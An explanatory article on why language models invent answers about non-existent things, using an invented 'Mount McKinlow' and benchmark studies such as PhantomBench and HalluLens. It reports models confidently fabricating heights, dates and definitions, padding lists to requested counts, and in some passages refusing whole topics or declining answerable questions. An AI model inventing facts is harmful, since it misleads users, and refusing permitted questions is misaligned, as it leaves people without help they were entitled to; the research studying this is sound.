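# Why language models invent answers about things that do not exist: plausible names and questions that call for a number

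## What happens when a language model is asked about a mountain that does not exist?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text in reply to text, and much of what they write about the world is correct. But they sometimes answer a question about an invented person, place or work as they would a question about a real one, with specific, confident details and no warning to the reader. Researchers usually call such an answer a hallucination. They often study hallucinations by asking models about made-up names, because there is no true answer for the model to have learned and any detail in the reply must come from somewhere else.

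One such question is "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" Searches of the web and Wikipedia turn up no such mountain. Its name differs only in the last two letters from Mount McKinley, the Alaskan mountain also known as Denali, which is the highest in North America. (The US government changed the official name to Denali in 2015 and back to Mount McKinley in 2025, according to GovInfo's *Denali National Park and Preserve, Alaska*.) The US Geological Survey announced that Mount McKinley was 20,310 feet (6,190 metres) tall after climbers took GPS equipment to the summit (USGS, 2015).

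A model could reply to the McKinlow question in at least four ways:

- give an exact height;
- give McKinley's height without mentioning the change of mountain;
- ask whether the user meant McKinley;
- admit that it has no information about a Mount McKinlow.

Any exact height given for McKinlow is an error, because the mountain does not exist and has no height. A reply that gives McKinley's height, 20,310 feet, is harder to classify. If it attributes that height to McKinlow, it is also wrong. If it names McKinley, the statement is true but does not answer the user's question. Jung and Gonen (2026) call this silent substitution in *PhantomBench*, a test built from more than 60,000 invented terms and names. They do not count it as hallucination, but still consider it undesirable because the user is likely to overlook the switch.

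The other two replies are sound, at least in their main point, but real replies can mix the types. Jung and Gonen asked several models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", a fictional event their software had generated. Google's Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, first replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave a date for it. When Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model declined to answer, they found that 17.2% contained false or invented information in remarks about related things. A reply that corrects "McKinlow" to "McKinley" could likewise give the wrong height for McKinley.

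### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. It will probably read an unusual name such as "McKinlow", and write a height such as 20,310, as several tokens.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. This set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, examined in detail, it covers about 152,000 tokens. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product with one factor per token:

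P(reply | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The software can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The choice matters little when one token is far more probable than the rest. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o, partway through giving the height of Mount Bartle Frere in Australia, put 99.3% on the correct digits "611". When the probabilities are more even, sampling can give a different answer each time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

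This loop has no separate step for looking up a height or checking that the mountain exists. If the model makes any such check, it has to do so within the computation that produces the probabilities. A chatbot that can search the web does have a separate step, and Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps such products abstain.

The model performs that computation in a stack of layers. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer revises the list using the tokens that came before. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, and each hidden state holds 2,048 numbers. The model converts the last token's hidden state at the final layer into a probability for each possible next token. So once the model has processed "How tall is Mount McKinlow?", the hidden states already contain whatever it will use to choose the first token of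 its reply. Much of the evidence about invented answers comes from reading or altering these numbers.

The calculations inside the layers depend on billions of adjustable values, which developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, they adjust the values using an enormous body of text so that the model gives higher probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of knowledge, along with the errors and outdated information in the text, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) points out. In the second stage, developers train the base model further to follow requests and answer questions, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots.

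A base model works much like the autocomplete on a phone. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date fits there, and a base model may well supply one even if his birthday appears nowhere in its training text. Later training can teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual accuracy tests discourage this by rewarding guesses.

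In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) gave Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, an unfinished sentence describing "Mount Silverhorn", which Tuomi labels fictional, as the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps. The sentence broke off at "rises to", and Phi-2 continued with a height of about 2,800 metres. When the same sentence named Mount Cook, the real tallest peak there, Phi-2 continued with the correct height of 3,724 metres.

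Tuomi also measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at the point where the height begins. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of all the tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The entropy was 2.14 for Mount Cook and 2.36 for Mount Silverhorn, so the model was nearly as confident about the invented mountain as about the real one. This is one model and one pair of names, and the sentence gave the model a region and a rank, which the question "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" does not. Still, the result shows that a model can give a precise height, with a fairly concentrated distribution, for a mountain that does not exist.

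### Hallucination, confabulation and abstention

Definitions of hallucination differ in ways that matter for some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The first definition depends on whether the statement is true, and the second on whether the model had a basis for it.

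The second definition is more useful for explaining where an answer came from, so a hallucination here is a specific statement presented as fact that nothing in the model's training or the conversation supports. The two definitions mostly agree for a non-existent entity (a person, place, work or thing that a question names but that does not exist), and any specific attribute the model gives it counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), another test that uses invented names, applies the same rule, as do Jung and Gonen. The rule makes grading much easier because a grader can mark any height given for Mount McKinlow as wrong without looking up a correct one.

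"Hallucination" remains the usual term, but some researchers dislike it. In medicine, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, as *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and a model that writes down a false height has not perceived anything. Kazei prefers "confabulation", which means filling a gap with a plausible reconstruction without recognising it as wrong. That is closer to what seems to happen with Mount McKinlow. But Kazei applies the word to wrong answers about real films, scientists and events, so a confabulation in that study can be about something that exists.

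A model abstains when its reply contains an admission of ignorance, a doubt that the thing exists or a request for clarification instead of a guessed value. The hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model fails to abstain when it should. This rate varies widely between models and between kinds of question.

Jung and Gonen sort abstentions into finer categories. The abstentions in their study included admissions of uncertainty, requests for context, and information about a similar name on the assumption of a typo. Sometimes the reply split a name into its parts and guessed at its meaning. Other replies left out the requested attribute but treated the thing as real. A reply that Mount McKinlow has no officially recorded height would belong to this last group. Jung and Gonen's scoring would accept it because it contains no invented number, but it would leave the user believing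 that the mountain exists.

### Three cases that look alike

To the person reading the reply, an invented height for Mount McKinlow looks the same as two other kinds of mistake.

One kind of error comes from learning a wrong figure for a real mountain. According to National Geographic's *Mount McKinley (Denali)*, the published height of Mount McKinley was for decades 20,320 feet, a figure from the 1950s, and a 2013 radar survey gave 20,237. Both numbers must appear in many documents, so a model that gives 20,320 feet today may be repeating its training text faithfully. The definitions differ on this answer. It is false, so OpenAI's definition would count it as a hallucination, but it does have support in what the model learned. Better training text would help with this kind of error, but it could not supply a height for Mount McKinlow, which does not exist.

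Another case is a real but obscure entity, where a right answer exists but the model does not have it. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The missing fact may even have been in the training text. Kazei wrote 153 questions about obscure facts that were probably in Qwen3-1.7B's training text, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger), and the model failed on about two thirds of them.

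The model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Across all 784 of Kazei's questions, the tokens in correct answers had an average probability of about 0.90, compared with about 0.86 for the other answers, and the two groups overlapped heavily.

A guess about a non-existent entity can't be right, even by luck, but it's not obvious that this makes any difference inside the model. A remote Alaskan peak that no training document mentions and a peak that someone made up this morning are equally absent from the training data. Jung and Gonen's results are consistent with this. They compared how often models abstained on invented names, rare real names (no more than 15 occurrences in a collection of 3.4 billion documents) and common real names (at least 500). Over 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.777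 with abstention on rare names and only 0.306 with abstention on common ones. Similar behaviour doesn't prove that the same process produces it, but it does suggest that models treat names of things that don't exist much like names they have hardly ever seen.

Researchers face a milder version of the same problem, since they cannot prove that nothing has a given name. Jung and Gonen treated a name as non-existent if it had no exact match in their document collection. A web search later flagged 4.6% of the names they checked as existing, though removing those did not change their findings. The evidence that Mount McKinlow does not exist is also that searches did not find it, and they could have missed a hill that locals call by that name.

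When a model gives an exact height for Mount McKinlow, we need to explain why it answers when it could abstain, why it answers with a number, why it gives that number rather than another plausible height, and what the name contributes, given how closely it resembles McKinley.

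## How does the wording of a question call for a number?

Suppose a model has to continue the text "The height of Mount McKinlow, in feet, is". The next-token distribution narrows as the sentence goes on. After "The height of Mount McKinlow", the text could continue with "is", "was", "makes", a comma or many other tokens. Once ", in feet," has appeared, a remark about the view or a figure in metres is much less likely. After "is", most of the probability should go to digits or to words such as "about" and "approximately" that come just before digits, with a little left for "unknown" and "not".

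A model can learn this pattern without learning the height of any particular mountain, because sentences of this form name many different peaks and nearly all continue with a number. Once the model writes "14" and a comma, three more digits will almost certainly follow, and the sentence has no natural place left to say that the mountain doesn't exist.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured how much of an answer comes from the wording alone. They gave BERT, an older Google model that predicts missing words, sentences such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___", then hid the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___". They did this for 41 relations (links between an entity and an attribute, such as person and birthplace or mountain and height). For more than half of them, BERT's predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. BERT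 also gave the same few answers too often. In a test set with evenly spread answers, the five most common correct answers for a relation covered about 8% of the questions on average, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a possible mechanism in Pythia-2.8B, a small base model. They studied its attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads attended mainly to the words for the relation, such as "is in the country of", and raised the probability of many countries at once, mostly the same ones whatever the subject. Other heads attended to the subject and raised the probability of words connected with it, even words of the wrong kind. For example, given a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, they still raised the probability of "basketball". The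 model adds these contributions together, and the correct answer usually ends up most probable because both kinds of head raise it.

For Mount McKinlow, the wording could therefore make heights in general more probable even if the name contributes almost nothing. This is an extrapolation, because Chughtai and colleagues studied relations such as sports, countries and capital cities, and only facts that the model could recall. Their early results also suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

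### Splitting the probability of an answer

The probability that a model gives one particular height, say 14,200 feet, is a product of three factors:

P(14,200 | question) = P(answers) × P(number | answers) × P(14,200 | number)

Here "answers" means that the model offers a value rather than abstaining. The equation holds for any model, even one that doesn't make three separate decisions, because a reply that gives 14,200 gives a number, and a reply that gives a number is an answer. Each factor is a total over many possible replies, so a researcher could estimate it by sampling replies and counting.

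In a hypothetical example, a chatbot is asked "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" 1,000 times and declines to answer 700 times. Of its 300 answers, 290 contain a number and 10 give a vague description, such as "one of the taller peaks in the range". Six of the 290 numbers are 14,200. The factors are 0.30 for answering, 0.97 for giving a number when it answers, and 0.02 for choosing 14,200 when it gives a number. Their product is about 0.006.

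Suppose a base model continues "The height of Mount McKinlow, in feet, is" 1,000 times. It answers 950 times, 940 of the answers contain a number, and 19 of the numbers are 14,200. The factors are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.02, and their product is about 0.019. The share of replies with an invented number is 94%, up from 29% for the chat question. Nearly all of the increase comes from the higher chance of answering, since almost every answer to the chat question already contained a number.

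A question's wording can make it almost certain that any answer will be a number without determining whether the model answers. "When was X first introduced?" calls for a date as clearly as "How tall is X?" calls for a height, yet when Jung and Gonen asked such date questions about things they had invented, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 2% of them. The wording also does little to explain why a model would choose 14,200 over another height.

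### Questions that assume the mountain exists

"How tall is Mount McKinlow?" assumes that the mountain exists, which linguists call a presupposition. The ordinary answers to this question are all heights, but if there is no such mountain, a correct reply has to be something other than a height. "Is there a mountain called McKinlow?" does not assume that the mountain exists, and "no" is an ordinary answer to it. This difference may partly explain why models in Jung and Gonen's tests hallucinated less about whether an invented thing exists than about what it means.

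Early examples come from GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless, based on its answers to nonsense questions that he and David Bender had asked it. Sejnowski (2022) repeated two of the questions in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*. GPT-3 gave 10 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered 1978.

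Sejnowski then added a line to the prompt saying that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. GPT-3 now gave that reply to both questions, and still answered correctly that Barcelona hosted the 1992 Olympics. The two questions still called for a time and a year, but the added line had lowered the chance that GPT-3 would give one.

It is less clear that GPT-3 could tell sense from nonsense. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* argued that such a warning makes the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare, so the commenter guessed that a model might start with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a question is nonsense, and that the warning might raise this to 1 in 3. To become 80% confident, the model needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000 without the warning, but only by 8 with it. An odd combination of words, such as "transported"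 and "Egypt", might be enough for the smaller increase.

Other tests in that discussion fit the argument. One commenter told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. It gave that reply to a question about the first undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, and also to sensible but obscure questions about Warren Harding's great-grandparents and the size of Lysander Spooner's childhood home. Another commenter used almost the same prompt and got names for the great-grandparents, apparently wrong ones. In Sejnowski's own tests, a prompt that also covered questions with "no clear answer" led GPT-3 to call "How tall is an ant?" nonsense, because ants vary in size. ChatGPT, released later in 2022, reportedly handled Hofstadter's examples without any special prompt.

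Newer models still accept many false presuppositions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims and phrased each in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. The reasoning models they tested, which write out intermediate steps before replying, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall and 37–70% in the most demanding phrasing. Most of the claims concerned real things, so the figures do not apply directly to invented mountains. The most demanding phrasing also asked for an article supporting the claim instead of an answer to a question, so some of the increase may come from the change in task and not from the stronger presupposition.

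*Don't ‘Well, Actually’ Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested several methods for rejecting false presuppositions and found that they consistently lowered accuracy on questions whose presuppositions were true. The main cause was a fact-checking step that often rejected whatever it could not verify. A chatbot with such a step would probably reject Mount McKinlow, but also some real peaks that few people have written about. Most people who ask for the height of a mountain presumably have a real one in mind, so accepting the presupposition is usually right.

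### How the answer format leaves less room to abstain

A user can ask for McKinlow's height in several formats:

- an open sentence, "The height of Mount McKinlow, in feet, is";
- a chat question, "How tall is Mount McKinlow?";
- the same question followed by "Answer with a number only";
- a table of mountains with an empty cell in the height column.

All three wordings call for a number, but they differ in how easily the model can say something else. The chat question lets the model reply in any form. The open sentence can end with "unknown", but "there is no such mountain" would not fit grammatically after "is". Phi-2 gave a height for the fictional Mount Silverhorn in a sentence of this type. When the user says "Answer with a number only", the model has to disobey the instruction to abstain.

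The empty cell could hold "n/a" or a dash, but the filled rows are examples of what belongs there. Cao and colleagues tried something similar by putting "Obama was born in Hawaii" before the sentence about Jobs. Such examples made BERT better at choosing the right type of answer, but not at choosing among answers of that type, where the correct one moved up or down the ranking more or less at random. A column of other heights should likewise make a number more likely without giving the model any information about McKinlow.

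The format of a question doesn't explain every odd answer. Around 2025, chatbots including GPT-4 often answered "yes" to "answer with a single word: were any mammoths still alive in December". A person would take this to mean last December. The one-word limit leaves no room to ask, but it probably wasn't the cause, because GPT-4 also answered yes without a length limit and correctly answered no about several other extinct animals. A more likely cause is the many news articles about mammoths that survived on Wrangel Island much longer than scientists had thought. GPT-4 answered no when the question specified mainland mammoths. GPT-5 answered the original question correctly.

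Lists put more pressure on a model because they call for several answers in a row. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) made up an artist and gave models prompts such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura:", with "1." on the next line. The sentence presupposes 25 works, and the natural next token after "1." is the start of a title.

They counted list entries, not whole replies. They classed a new false entry as a hallucination and any entry that had already appeared as a repetition. Among Pythia models with fewer than a billion adjustable values, about 15% of the entries were hallucinations. In larger models the figure was over 30%, while repetition fell. None of these models abstained. Training had a similar effect on lists about real subjects: Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself early in training, and later produced more correct entries but also more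 invented ones. Instruction-tuned models generally repeated less and invented more than their base models. This makes the failure harder to notice, because a list of different, plausible titles doesn't look broken the way a list that repeats one title does.

The number 25 in the prompt was only part of the reason models invented entries. When Ivgi and colleagues removed it from prompts about real subjects, larger Pythia models still invented more entries than smaller ones (6.2 compared with 2.9). They also showed base models three short lists, each followed by a new topic. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then often changed the subject when they ran out of facts, but Pythia and OLMo, another open model family, improved only slightly. Asking instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more.

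More recent models also treat a requested count as a target. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to extract items from real documents into JSON, a structured data format. The instructions included a schema describing the fields to fill in. When the schema showed a minimum number of entries and the document had fewer, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, but the schema showed a minimum of three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

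Most of the padding was real text from the document, but a question about Mount McKinlow comes with no document to take text from. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but they then missed more of the real items.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) is the closest test to asking a model to fill in an empty table cell. Usman showed 13 models a social media post with the number of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and asked how people had reacted. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered in ordinary prose, it made up a reaction in 2% of trials. It never did so when filling in a JSON form that offered "insufficient evidence" as an option. When the form had required fields and no such option, it made up a reaction in all 40 trials. The post and the question were the same each time, so the format must have caused the change.

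The effect varied by model. The nine open-weight models already made up reactions in 65–100% of their prose replies, which left less room for the form to increase the rate. They also rarely used the option to report insufficient evidence. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made up reactions in 55% of its prose replies but in none of the trials with required fields, because it refused to fill in the form every time. Such a refusal is honest, but software that expects JSON would treat it as an error.

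The type of field mattered too. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It had to pick the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it picked one in all 20 trials. In a field for a quotation from the customer, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available. Usman did not test numbers, but a height field that accepts only digits is more like the fixed list, because the model can't use it to say that the mountain may not exist.

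## How often do models answer questions about things that do not exist, and does the kind of question matter?

How often models answer questions about things that don't exist, instead of abstaining, varies widely. In PhantomBench, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.4% of the questions about dates, while Gemma 3 12B answered 86.7% of the questions about meanings. Both the model and the kind of question contribute to this gap.

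### How PhantomBench makes its names

Jung and Gonen built the 62,411 names in PhantomBench from parts of real ones. Of these, 36,901 imitate technical terms from medicine, science and law. Their software made each one by replacing half the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word joins the start of "enteric" to the end of "macromolecule". The other 25,510 names are for supposed events, creative works and places, and the software made them by attaching rarer words to a common pattern, such as "Wagner" to "Battle for".

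Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a document collection of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches to 109,573 candidate names in four styles of capitalisation, and removed 31,001 of them. They also removed some entity names that repeated the same pattern too often. Because an exact search can miss a real term with slightly different wording, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest variants of 2,260 names. Dolma contained a variant of 6.9% of these names, but excluding them changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

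Few of the names are much like "Mount McKinlow". Nearly half are medical terms, and only 441 come from the mixed category of creative works and places, where an invented mountain would fit best. Some are clumsy, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". Two English speakers who rated a sample found the invented entity names less specific than rare real ones. If models abstain more often when a name looks odd, they would answer questions about natural-sounding names more often than they did in this test.

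There were four main kinds of question:

- existence, such as "Is 'X' a real event?";
- meaning, such as "What does 'X' refer to?";
- date, such as "When did the event 'X' take place?";
- place, such as "Where was the event 'X' held?"

Only the first kind of question leaves open whether the thing is real. Six widely used open-weight models answered questions about every name, and 17 other models answered questions about smaller subsets. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained. On 120 replies that four people also labelled, it agreed with the group about as well as any one of the four did. It was also one of the 23 models tested, so some of the replies it graded were its own.

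### Rates for different questions

The six main models had average hallucination rates of 16.2% on questions about existence, 22.0% on dates, 28.7% on places and 33.4% on meanings. Without Gemma 3 12B, these averages would fall to 10.2%, 11.1%, 17.7% and 22.8%. In the category of creative works and places, the six models averaged about 18% for existence, 24% for dates, 29% for meanings and 35% for places.

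The table below shows the hallucination rates of four models on a subset of 1,200 invented events, works and places. GPT-OSS 20B is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, run here at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.6 Flash is the newest Google model in the test. With this many names, chance could move a rate by up to about three percentage points.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
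|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

Presupposition had the strongest effect on GPT-OSS 20B. It rarely said that an invented thing existed when asked directly, but it usually named a location when the question assumed that the thing existed. So the model had some basis for rejecting these names, which the other questions mostly didn't trigger. The wording of the existence questions may also help the model reject invented names, since people seldom ask whether a well-known event is real. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit this pattern, because it said that invented things existed more often than it gave dates for them.

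Models also do well when a question gives them the ordinary option of saying they don't know. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 45 fictional people, papers and pieces of software, mixed in with thousands of real ones. They told the models to reply "unknown" if they did not recognise the name. The frontier models almost always withheld an answer about the fictional names, and smaller open-weight models produced most of the invented answers.

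In a second experiment, Li and Shi gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about. Across 684 pairs of a fictional name and a real one that the model knew, the fictional name won or tied only once. When both names were fictional, the models replied "neither" 95–100% of the time. A question like "How tall is Mount McKinlow?" doesn't offer that option, although the model can still say that it doesn't know the mountain.

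### Does asking for a number lead to more invention?

Date questions usually have lower hallucination rates than questions that accept a description. All six main models answered date questions less often than either meaning or place questions. We would expect the opposite if asking for a number caused models to invent things.

The results for other models are similar but less uniform. Jung and Gonen give rates for 17 models on the 1,200 entity names. All 17 answered fewer date questions than place questions, and 12 also answered fewer date questions than meaning questions. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Qwen models. Qwen 3 32B was the clearest exception, answering 33.4% of date questions and 23.5% of meaning questions.

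For technical terms, Jung and Gonen also asked where the name came from, what the thing is used for and how it relates to similar things. Models hallucinated more often on these questions than on questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest this is because these questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. That is close to the opposite of the idea that a narrow answer type makes a model more likely to invent an answer.

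Asking for a number therefore doesn't by itself raise the hallucination rate. This is compatible with Usman's results for required form fields, because those forms also prevented models from abstaining, while models answering PhantomBench's questions could reply in any form.

The date results do not apply directly to heights, because none of the questions asks for a height or any other measurement. Many technical terms also have no obvious date, whereas every mountain has a height. Asked when "levamisole dermatitis" first emerged, a model can reply that the condition has no particular date. The scoring counts this as abstention, even though the reply implies that the condition is real. Such replies probably lower the measured rate at which models answer date questions about terms. They should matter less for festivals, elections and battles, which have dates, and the gap between date and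 place questions remains for those topics.

A model can also use the words in an invented name to answer a meaning question, but they don't help it answer a date question, such as when a disease was first described. "Urodynamic carotid stenosis" is an invented disease, but each of its words has a meaning, and a model can combine them into a definition. The scoring counts this as abstention if the model openly presents the definition as a guess from the parts of the name, and as hallucination if it presents the definition as fact.

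The height of an invented mountain may be somewhere in between, because you can't tell it from the name, but the word "Mount" narrows the range of plausible answers. A better test would ask models for the height, location and history of the same invented mountains, and give them the same option to abstain each time.

### Differences between subjects and between models

*HalluLens* has two tests with invented names, and both show that the subject matters a great deal. In one, software combined words from real names into 8,000 invented names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. In the other, language models made up 1,950 names of businesses, events and products. The questions were general requests that presupposed the thing existed, such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica". The 13 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

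All 13 models had higher hallucination rates on names made by mixing real ones than on names written by language models. GPT-4o's rates were 65.9% on the mixed names and 18.7% on the others. Mixing real names may make more convincing fakes, but the two sets also cover different subjects. Within the mixed set alone, GPT-4o's rate was 91.4% for bacteria and 21.8% for medicines. There are so many obscure species with Latin names that an unfamiliar one is not very surprising.

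Two Gemma 2 models answered no questions about invented medicines because they declined to give information about any medicine. Both answered close to 90% of questions about invented bacteria. A low answer rate on one subject can therefore reflect a general refusal to discuss that subject rather than an ability to spot invented names.

Larger models are not consistently better. In PhantomBench, Qwen 3 models mostly improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter version did much worse. On questions about the places of invented entities, its rate was 43.1%, up from 16.1% for the 14B version. On the same questions, Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 36.2%, compared with 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B.

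The two Llama models differ in version as well as size, and *HalluLens* helps separate these factors. Averaged over its two tests, the rate was 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 24.0% for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.9% for Llama 3.1 405B, so the largest model did best. Llama 3.3 70B had a rate of 40.8%. The change of version raised the rate more than the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters did. Differences in how Meta trained the two versions are a likely reason.

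Newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.6 Flash had higher rates than Gemini 3.5 Flash for meanings, dates and places. On the 1,200 entity names, the rate rose from 18.9% in the older model to 30.8% in the newer one for meanings, and from 10.8% to 14.3% for dates.

The evidence on reasoning is hard to interpret. GPT-OSS 20B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had higher rates than most of the other models when the question presupposed that the thing existed, but they differ from those models in much more than reasoning. Comparing two settings of the same model is fairer. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning effort from low to medium, its rate for the dates of invented entities fell from 56.2% to 38.0%.

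The rate covers only finished replies, and at medium effort fewer than half of the replies to those date questions finished within the length limit. If the model tended to reach the limit on names for which it would have invented something, part of that fall is not a real improvement. At high effort, so few replies finished that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

Specialist training also has mixed effects. Jung and Gonen tested three specialist models on invented terms from their own fields and compared each with a general model from the same family:

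| Field | General model | Rate | Specialist model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1% | MedGemma 4B | 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B | 66.8% | BioMistral 7B | 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B | 63.8% | SaulLM 7B | 89.7% |

Knowing more medicine or law could help a model notice that a term doesn't exist in the field, but it could also help the model invent a convincing definition. These results don't show which happened in each case, and the developers also used different training methods.

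### Low rates can come from abstaining too often

A model that declined every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. In PhantomBench, the three main models with the lowest hallucination rates (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also abstained more often than the others on questions about common real things, so some of their success probably comes from a general reluctance to answer.

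*HalluLens* shows how strong this reluctance to answer can be. Besides the invented names, it includes 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83.1% of them, although Wikipedia was probably in its training data. Mistral 7B declined only 7.8%, but its hallucination rate on the invented names was 86.4%. GPT-4o did better than this trade-off would predict. It declined 4.1% of the Wikipedia questions and answered 52.6% correctly, and its hallucination rate on the invented names was 42.3%, about half of Mistral's.

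Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in *KGHaluBench*, using only real things. They picked entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three particular details. Their software first checked whether the model had abstained. If not, it compared the reply with a description of the entity to see whether the model had the right entity, and then checked the details. The comparison with the description agreed with human judgement about 79% of the time.

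Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right thing in 38.8% of replies. Llama abstained in 31.2% of all replies and described something else in 30.0%, whereas Gemma abstained in 2.5% and described something else in 58.7%.

Such figures allow a rough comparison with invented names. Robertson and colleagues' results imply that, of the things a model either declined to describe or described wrongly, Gemma 2 9B described about 96% wrongly, GPT-4.1 97%, GPT-5 42% and GPT-5 mini 7%. GPT-4.1 had much more knowledge than Gemma but was no more likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. GPT-5 mini abstained on half of the questions, probably including some it could have answered.

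A model can identify the thing a user means and still get its details wrong, such as a mountain's height. GPT-5 described the wrong thing in only 8.2% of the replies in which it did not abstain, but Robertson and colleagues' measure of wrong details was 23.9%. For an invented mountain, the only possible failure is describing the wrong thing, because an invented mountain has no correct details.

Abstentions can also contain invented details. Jung and Gonen checked 64 and found such details in 17.2% of them. One reply from Qwen 3 8B, for example, cast doubt on whether a "Delta Air train crash" had happened but then described a plane grounded in 2017 by a derailment near Atlanta's airport, a detail that Jung and Gonen marked as invented. If the 17.2% figure were typical, a model with a hallucination rate of 14% would include something invented in nearly 29% of its replies, but the sample is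 too small for more than a rough estimate.

### Invented things and rare real things

Abstention on invented names correlated more strongly with abstention on rare real names (0.777) than with abstention on common ones (0.306), as the first section described.

The first correlation arises partly because some models abstain more than others on everything. But general reluctance can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation is lower for common names, even with the same models and the same kinds of question. That lower figure may exaggerate the contrast, though, because most models rarely abstain on common things and small differences are hard to correlate.

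Models also abstain in similar ways on invented and rare names. Jung and Gonen compared the mix of their five types of abstention for two groups of names using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of type k in the two groups. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no types. Across eight models, the median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare names, 0.43 between invented and common names, and 0.42 between rare and common names. With common names, the models more often assumed that the thing existed and said that the question didn't apply to it.

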